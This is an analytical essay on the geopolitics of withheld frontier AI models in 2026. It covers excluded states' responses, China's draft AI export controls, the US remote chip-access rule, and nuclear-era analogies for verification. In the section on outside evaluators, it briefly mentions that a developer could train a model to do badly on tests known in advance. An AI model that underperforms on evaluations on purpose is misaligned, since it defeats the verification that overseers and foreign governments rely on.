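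Some evidence counts against the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI called for controls to protect their profits. Both companies supported their calls by pointing to models whose testing and release they had paused themselves. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to anyone, a decision that is hard to explain as protecting profits. The June order hurt Anthropic and left its competitor alone. Both companies also objected to the specific controls the government imposed, and Anthropic asked for a transparent process, set out in statute and applied equally to all frontier developers. Restricting open-source models would have helped the incumbents most, but the administration's review exempts those models and covers closed ones.

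The reply is more convincing for some restrictions than for others. When a company holds back its own product, it bears much of the cost itself, though it may recover some of it through a better reputation or the loyalty of selected customers. When it asks the government to restrict other people's models, it may gain whether or not the danger is real. A restriction can be both profitable and justified, so the proposer's motives are poor evidence of whether it is justified.

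Published criteria would help outsiders tell whether a restriction is motivated by safety, politics or a competitor's interests. If a gatekeeper said in advance which test results would end a restriction, outsiders could see whether it lifted the restriction when a model passed. The administration has classified its framework, so a company or foreign government that is refused access cannot tell which of these was the reason.

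## How excluded states respond

A government that cannot use a withheld model must still protect its hospitals, banks and power stations from attackers who may soon have something similar. It can ask the gatekeeper for access, build or borrow a substitute, restrict something of its own that others want, or join other governments in the same position. Many governments do several of these at once. Some of their reasons predate the restrictions of 2026, so the effect of exclusion is easy to overstate.

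### Bargaining for access

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, POLITICO asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe about it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, which had given it some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. Britain's AISI had already tested the model, and a British minister said it had acted on the results.

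The Decoder attributes this difference to technical skill. AISI had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and experience of testing at least 16 models, including three before their public launch. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay and slow hiring had left important posts empty. A company benefits from showing its model to people who can find problems with it. Britain's unusually close intelligence partnership with the United States may also have helped, and we can't separate the two explanations from one case.

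The EU usually draws its negotiating strength from its market, since companies must obey its rules to sell there. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on sale. Withholding a product can thus weaken a foreign regulator's position as well as deny its country the product. Under the EU's guidelines, however, even internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service offered in the EU.

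In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to more countries, reportedly including France, Germany, Italy, India, Japan and South Korea. The Australian magazine Information Age cites press reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency would also get access. Australia's agencies, which had received only a briefing in the weeks after the April announcement, could now use the model.

Access gave these organisations a chance to find and repair flaws in their own systems. They keep those repairs and the experience their staff gained, even if they lose access. But a partner has no guaranteed access to the next model, which it will need once attackers have caught up with the current one. The US order of June cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else, and even AISI, the best-placed foreign tester in April, had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

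A gatekeeper can also ask for something in return for access. The United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework with the United States for a very large AI campus and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Such bargains strengthen joint defence among the states that make them. They also give each state a reason to cut technical ties with the other bloc, and those ties may be useful when rivals want to negotiate restraint.

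### Building or hedging

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines whether a country without a leading AI developer could build one, and concludes that only the United States and China can currently sustain one. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models.

The main obstacle to catching up is that the leading models keep improving. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, while better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Suppose a leading model costs $100 million to train today. At those rates, matching it in two years would cost about $12.5 million, but training a leading model then would cost about $576 million. A determined state can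 therefore always afford an old model, but it falls further behind if it spends the same amount each year.

Training is only part of the expense. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, the centrepiece of a well-funded national programme, draws about 5 megawatts. National projects also tend to replace one kind of dependence with another. About 70% of the projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American.

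Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that states pay for the parts of independence they can afford:

| What the state controls | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that can run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdrawing its model |
| Its own data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreigners seeing sensitive information |
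| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by the global market |
| People who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what it obtains |

Excluded states could also make agreements with the producing states that guarantee continued access, set out published criteria for any restriction, and require consultation before one is imposed. Small states could share computing centres. Important organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model ready in case those suppliers fail. They should store the model's weights themselves, because a government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off a service.

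This fallback works better for some tasks than others. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. A ministry could use such a model to sort alerts, review code and decide which patches to install first, but it could not rely on the model to find everything a better-equipped attacker would find.

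A fallback can also make a state more willing to depend on a gatekeeper. In an invented example, access to a foreign model is worth 40 a year more than the best alternative, and the concessions that secure it cost 25 a year whether or not the access lasts. If the gatekeeper cuts off access, the state loses the 40 and suffers a further 30 in disruption. With *w* as the chance of a cut-off in a given year, the bargain is worth

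40(1 − *w*) − 30*w* − 25 = 15 − 70*w*,

so the state should accept only if *w* is below about 21%. If a fallback costing 3 a year reduces the disruption from 30 to 5, the bargain is worth 12 − 45*w*, and the state can accept a risk of up to about 27%. A gatekeeper that wants allies to rely on it thus has some reason to welcome their hedging, although a better alternative also leaves it with less bargaining power.

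Many critics of restriction say that it pushes users towards open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski connect this with research on states that exploit their central position in economic networks, which suggests that coercion encourages others to leave and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster. In one actual case, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to defend its network. A survey cited by an association of small technology companies is weaker evidence. Nearly half of the start-ups that responded ran most of their work on open-weight models, but these models are also cheap, and the survey does not show how many users switched because they were denied a closed one.

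Relying on open-weight models as a hedge also depends on governments. In July, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia published a statement defending open weights. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the United States decides, but only if it has the hardware, which for Kimi K3 means at least 64 AI chips working together, according to its developer's recommendation. The country also needs someone to keep publishing new models.

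Woodward and Rogoyski's paper has not been peer reviewed, and they accept that they are generalising from one withdrawal, which the US government partly reversed within weeks. This weakens their case for hedging less than it weakens their prediction that more withdrawals will follow, because a hospital, for example, needs a fallback even if a cut-off is unlikely.

### Britain's bomb and the rivals of GPS

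Britain is the classic case of an ally that built its own version of a withheld capability. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and the two governments secretly agreed to continue cooperating after the war. Most members of the US Congress did not know about this agreement when Congress passed the McMahon Act in August 1946. The act barred the US government from sharing atomic information with any other country. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, which Britain tested in October 1952.

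Britain had started work toward a bomb before the McMahon Act excluded it, so exclusion alone does not explain its decision. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued in August 1945 that the only answer to an atomic bomb on London was the ability to drop one on another great city. That December, eight months before the Act, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. They also believed a great power should have the most powerful weapon, and they were unsure whether American forces would stay to defend Europe. When ministers discussed the cost of a uranium plant in October 1946, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a bomb with a British flag on it so that no successor would have to put up with the way his American counterpart had just talked to him.

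Britain would probably have wanted a bomb even without the McMahon Act. The Act made the project slower and more expensive because British scientists had to rediscover what Americans already knew. It also meant Britain could no longer rely on a joint programme, and it made independence more attractive to ministers who had expected to be treated as partners.

Britain's nuclear weapons programme eventually gave it the leverage to restore cooperation with the United States. In 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information with Britain again. Alarm about Sputnik had made Americans keener to work with allies, and the British tests had shown that Britain had something to contribute. Britain then came to rely on American missiles. In 1962, the United States cancelled the missile Britain had planned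 to base its deterrent on, then agreed to sell Britain a different one.

Few countries excluded from frontier AI could repeat Britain's development of its own atomic bomb. British scientists had learned a great deal about making a bomb on the Manhattan Project, and a bomb like the one tested in 1945 was still a formidable weapon in 1952. If a country took six years to match Claude Mythos Preview, attackers would long since have had better models.

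States may build their own version of a service if they think its supplier might withdraw it, as the history of satellite navigation suggests. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou.

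This explanation fits Galileo fairly well. European governments agreed to fund its development in 2002, two years after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal, so they were responding more to what the United States could do in future than to any exclusion at the time. But they also wanted contracts for their space companies, a share of the receiver market and a system under civilian control. GLONASS began as a Soviet military project, with its first launch in 1982, and the Cold War is enough to explain it. China wanted its armed forces to be able to navigate without American help, and a government preparing for a possible conflict with the United States would have wanted that however generous the civilian GPS service was.

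In 2004, the United States and the EU agreed to make the civilian signals of GPS and Galileo compatible, and ordinary phones now combine several systems. In 2007, the US government announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would lack the ability to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. This was a limited version of Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantee, since the United States could still jam signals in a particular area, and it came too late to stop Galileo.

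Building duplicate satellite navigation systems did little harm to civilian cooperation, because a second signal makes everyone's receivers more reliable. A second model that finds software flaws is more dangerous, because its holder could use it to attack others. If exclusion leads several states to build such models, they may be less vulnerable to a cut-off but more vulnerable to attacks from one another.

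### China's limits on its own models

China is the only excluded state with leading models of its own to withhold. On 8 July 2026, The Straits Times published *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. It said officials had spent the past month discussing limits on overseas access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. The founder of the security company 360 had said publicly that China needed its own Mythos.

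Two weeks later, The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the talks covered whether to let foreign users download model weights. Restricting downloads would affect a fallback that many excluded countries were starting to rely on.

On 16 October, China's government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the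 computing threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

Under the draft, China would also ban exports of some AI technology for attacking networks or generating malicious code, and would require a licence to export some tools that find flaws, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Officials would struggle to apply these categories to a general model like Claude Mythos Preview.

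The list was still a draft on 17 November, but a requirement to register exports of the listed technologies had already taken effect in October. It applied to transfers that companies had begun but not finished. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that the government wants better information before deciding what to license.

The draft is much milder than the July reports suggested. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and that other exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet. ChinaTalk points out that companies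 have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, so the draft may bring some releases forward.

It is hard to call China's restrictions retaliation. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country, though a government planning to retaliate might say the same. But some of the steps came before the US order of June. In April, China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up, and in May an official court journal described a meeting of legal experts who proposed keeping the most sensitive models within the country. China also has commercial reasons to stop foreigners from buying its best companies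 and ideas.

Fear of Mythos probably made Chinese officials more receptive to controls they had other reasons to want. In The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that China would have to accept that some of its own models would eventually be dangerous, and compared Beijing's position with Washington's a few months earlier. On this view, the two governments were reacting to the same change in technology as well as to each other.

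If China did tighten the final rules, American companies with their own models would lose less than companies in countries such as India, where many developers build on Chinese weights. A third country could then depend on the US government for closed models and on the Chinese government for open ones. The change may do less harm to relations between the United States and China, because a Chinese official who has argued for keeping a dangerous model at home will find it harder to claim that Washington could only have hostile reasons for doing the same.

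### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

States can also seek influence together. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to at least 34.

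China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It will be based in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a regional body of communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technology and services among the organisation's objectives. That goal appeals to governments that have to ask a foreign company or official for access.

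The official descriptions explain the organisation's aims much more clearly than its powers. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions cooperation, governance and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but no right to inspect developers, no power to approve or stop a model, and no duty on members to supply each other with models. An organisation without such powers can still train officials, share advice and help its members agree on standards, but it could not replace a model that Anthropic or the US government had withdrawn unless China chose to provide one.

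Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. That was about nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so exclusion from the model did not cause the proposal. Earlier American limits on chips may have played a part, as may China's wish for influence over global rules. The restrictions of 2026 could have made joining more attractive, but several of the founding governments were already close to Beijing.

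In the month of the signing, China promoted wider access to AI through the organisation while discussing restrictions on its own best models. Membership would have a clear practical value if the final export rules let members obtain those models easily. If members have to wait for licences like everyone else, they will have joined a discussion forum whose strongest supplier also controls access to its best models.

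A forum that includes governments without advanced models could be useful for setting shared rules, because these governments have little say in bargaining between the producers. The danger is that two groups of countries adopt different ways of testing models and reporting flaws, which would make it harder to quickly repair a software flaw that affects both.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

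Excluded states lose access to finished models, and the United States also tries to stop China from building comparable ones by denying it advanced chips. Chinese companies have responded partly by renting such chips abroad. A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre without the chips entering China.

On 19 November 2026, a new US Commerce Department rule began to restrict such rentals. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The supplier is also treated as knowing this if it cannot get enough information from the data centre to check.

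The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit, less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000 chips. The rule adds together data centres that work as one, so companies cannot avoid it by spreading a job across several buildings.

The rule covers exporters and also data centre operators, even operators that had no part in importing the chips. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that centres already supplying significant computing power to the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence. The department will consider applications case by case. The only notable exception is for systems that recommend products or content without generating anything new.

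A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the department thinks buyers there may pass them on. American companies in those countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Brazilian ministry that wanted its own advanced chips to run an open-weight model might therefore need American approval, while an exempt American cloud company in Brazil would not. This makes the fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend harder to build in these countries. Indonesia and Brazil had joined the Shanghai organisation four months earlier.

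The rule's legal basis is uncertain, as it was for the June order. The department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed the legislation, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether the department has authority for every part of the rule.

### Delay and lasting leverage

Reports of delays in China appeared within a week of the rule taking effect. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin relays a Reuters report of 26 November that Z.ai was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, said the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all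 its overseas computing power.

The rule probably didn't cause all of the first delay. It had been in force for only a week, and existing data centres had until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Some operators may have cut off Chinese customers early to be safe. But American developers had also been trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation efforts by Z.ai and Moonshot, among others. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distilling American models.

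Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects the effects of cutting off American models' outputs to appear first, because this slows the refinement of existing Chinese models. He expects most of the damage from losing rented chips to come later, since that affects the long initial training runs for new flagship models. Moonshot warned of a complete loss of overseas computing, which may not happen if the department grants some licences.

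The evidence that Chinese chips can make up the difference is also thin. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. The consultant Paul Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the shift could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. These are informed opinions, and Chan's proposed test is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

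Both analysts could be right about the short and the long term, because a denial that delays a rival may also reduce the power to delay it again. In another invented example, foreign chips are worth 100 a year to a country, and its own are worth 40. If the supplier keeps selling, the domestic chips improve by 5 a year. If the supplier stops, the country puts far more money into them and they improve by 15 a year. The table shows how much worse off the country is without foreign chips:

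| Years from now | If the supplier keeps selling | If the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 |

The supplier imposes losses of 150 over the first four years if it stops selling, but after that it has no hold over the country. If it sells, it imposes no losses and can still threaten a loss of 40 in the fourth year to obtain a concession. Stopping makes more sense if the next few years matter much more than later ones, for example because defenders need time to repair software, while selling is better if the supplier hopes to trade access for a lasting agreement.

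If the supplier's chips also improve, raising the value of access by 10 a year, the country is still worse off by 40 after four years of denial, instead of having caught up. If domestic chips would have improved by 15 a year even with access to foreign ones, the supplier loses no leverage by denying that access.

China's situation is somewhere between these cases. The United States began tightening its controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, so the Chinese government already had strong reasons to support Huawei, and the November rule can add only a limited amount to that support. The rule changes more for individual companies. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. As long as they could rent those chips, they had less reason to make the difficult move to domestic ones.

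Even a temporary delay could help defenders. If GLM-5.5 slips from November to the first quarter of 2027, attackers wait two to four months longer for that model, on top of the four to seven months by which open-weight models had trailed closed ones. Attackers would regain some of that time if another developer published an equally capable model first. But as in the race models, denying access could raise enmity enough to outweigh the longer lead.

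The Commerce Department can still influence how much leverage it keeps. If it refuses every application, Chinese companies will have to move to domestic chips as fast as they can. If it licenses some computing power on conditions, they will have a reason to keep renting, and the United States will have something to offer or withdraw later. But after what happened in June, a Chinese company would be unwise to plan its next model around a licence the department might cancel.

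## Agreements while one side holds the capability

A company that rents chips under a foreign licence relies on a promise the foreign government can withdraw. Most bargains with a party that is withholding a capability have this weakness, because the weaker party makes a concession now in return for conduct it cannot enforce later. Between 1945 and 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed a bargain of this kind.

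### The American atomic monopoly

In June 1945, a month before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the War Department a warning now known as the Franck Report, after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, because Soviet physicists knew enough to retrace the American work within a few years. They were right. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

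The scientists also thought the way the United States revealed the bomb would affect the chances of an agreement. If it used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust a government that had prepared such a weapon in secret and then proposed to abolish it. They recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, but the government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without one.

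In March 1946, the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for international control of nuclear energy whose main drafters included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report rejected a treaty under which each country would run its own nuclear plants and inspectors would look for cheating. Much of the same equipment is used for reactors and bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a breach, so inspectors who found one would not need to determine its purpose.

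The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own territory would gain little and give the others time to react. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and could keep making bombs at first.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June. He kept the authority and the stages but added "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working.

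Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, a committee would work on controls, and the veto would stay. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The talks continued until 1949 without result.

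Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have let foreigners survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

An invented example shows why exchanging concessions in stages helps, and why it may not be enough. Suppose each side loses 60 by making its full concession and gains 100 from the other's, so both come out 40 ahead if both deliver. Whoever goes first risks losing 60. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, the first mover risks only 6 at each. But at the tenth step, the second mover has no more concessions to receive, so it does better by keeping its last one. If both foresee this, they also have less reason to complete the ninth step, and so on back to the first. The agreement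 therefore needs benefits that continue after the last step. Some concessions are also hard to divide, because a state cannot take back the location of its mines or the design of a bomb once it has revealed them.

### Why the negotiations failed

Historians disagree about whether better American terms would have worked. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans had done. Within two weeks of the attack on Hiroshima, and ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin set up a special committee to build one. This early start supports Holloway's argument, although a leader can start a programme and still be willing to trade it away.

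Other historians hold Washington more responsible. In *The Winning Weapon* (1980), Gregg Herken describes American officials who expected their monopoly to last much longer than it did and to give them diplomatic leverage. They had little reason to offer generous terms. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), stress espionage. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and made sharing atomic knowledge much harder to defend in the United States. Congress passed the McMahon Act while the UN talks were under way.

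Barton Bernstein concluded in a 1974 essay that neither government would accept the risks the other required it to take. His explanation fits the evidence best. Baruch's attack on the veto made the plan less attractive, but Soviet diplomats also rejected international ownership and deep inspection, which came from the earlier, more generous plan. The veto may not have mattered much, because if a great power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war with it whatever the voting rules.

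The comparison with AI has limits. The authority could have controlled atomic energy through uranium, which every bomb programme needed. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but China makes some of its own, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. The United States government owned its bombs, while the leading models belong to multiple private companies. Unlike a bomb, a model that finds software flaws can also help repair them, so its holder can give others some protection immediately. Baruch could offer little beyond the prospect of nuclear power.

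AI negotiators would also have less time. The UN commission took six and a half months to vote on the Baruch Plan, and a negotiation of that length would use up most or all of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks. The stakes in 2026 were lower, since no model could destroy a city. The dispute over who takes the first risk and the Franck group's point about secrecy apply better to AI, because neither depends on what the capability is.

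### Inspection that proves compliance but exposes secrets

Soviet leaders had a military reason to fear inspection, since an attacker could have used a list of their factories to choose targets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) centres on this problem. As *The Manhattan Trap* summarises their argument, arms races are so expensive that states should agree to avoid them far more often than they do, but monitoring is the obstacle. It must reveal enough for each side to be sure that the other is complying, but if it reveals too much, a state may be safer paying for the race.

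Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows how real the fear can be. UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and in early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. The United States and Britain had bombed some of those forces' buildings the month before. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had largely complied on that point, but Saddam would not allow the openness that would have proved it, partly because he did not want Iran to see how weak he was.

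In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to assess which technologies make the trade-off worst. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, determines how deeply inspectors must look. Integration, or how widely a technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy, determines how much else they will see.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 more to each state than a race, and a state that cheats undetected gains another 8. If inspectors catch it, the race resumes and the state loses both gains. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* × *i*, where *d* is distinguishability and *i* is the depth of inspection, both between 0 and 1. Cheating is then worth 18 × (1 − *d* × *i*) on average, so restraint holds only if *d* × *i* is at least about 0.44. Inspection also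 exposes secrets, which is a loss to the state of *L* × *i*, where *L* is higher for a more integrated technology. The state will sign only if this loss is no more than 10.

| Distinguishability (*d*) | Secrets at risk (*L*) | Depth needed | Depth the state will accept | Agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 49% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 20 | 49% | 50% | Barely |
| 0.5 | 10 | 89% | 100% | Yes |
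| 0.5 | 20 | 89% | 50% | No |

Only a technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated rules out agreement here, and even then a larger benefit from restraint can make agreement possible. If restraint is worth 20 instead of 10, the depth needed in the last row falls to 57%, and the state will accept 100%.

General AI belongs in the last row because armed forces and businesses can run the same model on the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues was just as pessimistic about inspecting general AI.

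*The Manhattan Trap* accepts this for AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and to be separate from the economy until it is finished. A state could protect its secrets by keeping the training computers separate from those that run military AI. They also think states would value restraint enough to accept considerable exposure. They admit in a footnote that the project would be harder to spot if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

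Their exception is narrower than it looks. The limits they favour would apply to projects that build the most advanced general systems. In 2026 those projects belong to companies that sell their models to banks, hospitals and ministries, so inspectors at Anthropic or Alibaba would see a great deal of commercial work. With a limit on something countable, such as the computing power used in one training run, inspectors would not need to determine a project's purpose, much as they would not have needed to determine what an enrichment plant was for under the 1946 plan. But they would not learn from such a limit whether the resulting model could hack into a power station. Katzke and Futerman themselves suggest separate agreements for systems that automate cyberwarfare.

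### Separating knowledge from use

A holder that refuses to share its model or open its laboratories to a rival's inspectors can still share something. Four arrangements do this in different ways:

| Arrangement | What the holder discloses | Who receives it | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the developer | How capable and how safe its unreleased models are | The evaluators, who pass on their conclusions | Training methods and model weights |
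| Notice of incidents | That something went wrong, and whom it may affect | The other government | Most of what the model can do |
| Guaranteed access for allies' defenders | Use of the model on agreed terms | Approved organisations in allied countries | Weights, methods and other users' findings |
| Shared benefits | Repairs, warnings and other results | Anyone, including rivals | The model itself |

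None of them limits what the holder may build, so they cannot replace an agreement on restraint, but they may reduce the suspicion that makes one impossible.

### Outside evaluators and the calls for pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

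Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI's November agreement with four organisations was a step toward this, and METR had been examining Anthropic since August. These commitments cover only inspection. Neither company promised to keep to a particular speed. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break American competition law.

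Evaluators could make a promise of restraint easier to check by detecting breaches sooner. If they measured a developer's best internal model every 13 weeks, the next measurement would come, on average, about six and a half weeks after a breach that began at a random time. Analysis and publication would take longer still. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and METR published its findings a week later. Whether that is fast enough depends on the critical lag, which nobody can yet calculate for real developers.

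A foreign government also has to believe the evaluators. None of the four organisations that OpenAI chose is Chinese, and the developer usually decides what they may publish. To address a similar problem in nuclear inspections, American, Russian and international specialists worked between 1996 and 2002 to design equipment that could measure plutonium from a dismantled warhead without revealing its shape or exact composition. Inspectors saw only a green or red light showing whether the material met agreed criteria.

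An AI equivalent would be a set of tests that both governments had approved. An evaluator would run them on a developer's best model and report only whether the result was above a threshold. The developer could keep its methods private, and the rival would learn what it most needed to know. But each side might suspect the other of tampering with the tests. The same worry slowed the nuclear work, and the three parties never put that equipment into routine use. A developer could also train its model to do badly on tests it knew in advance. Above all, testing one model cannot prove that the developer has no better one on another server, so evaluators would also need records of training runs and computer use, which are the records a company least wants to share.

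### Notice of incidents

The United States and China have begun to set up the second arrangement. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of regular trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported from a Commerce Ministry briefing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue.

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, but the visit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. On 25 September, however, the White House published a fact sheet announcing further talks by November and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech on 10 November,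 Bessent spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents and said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, it was not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

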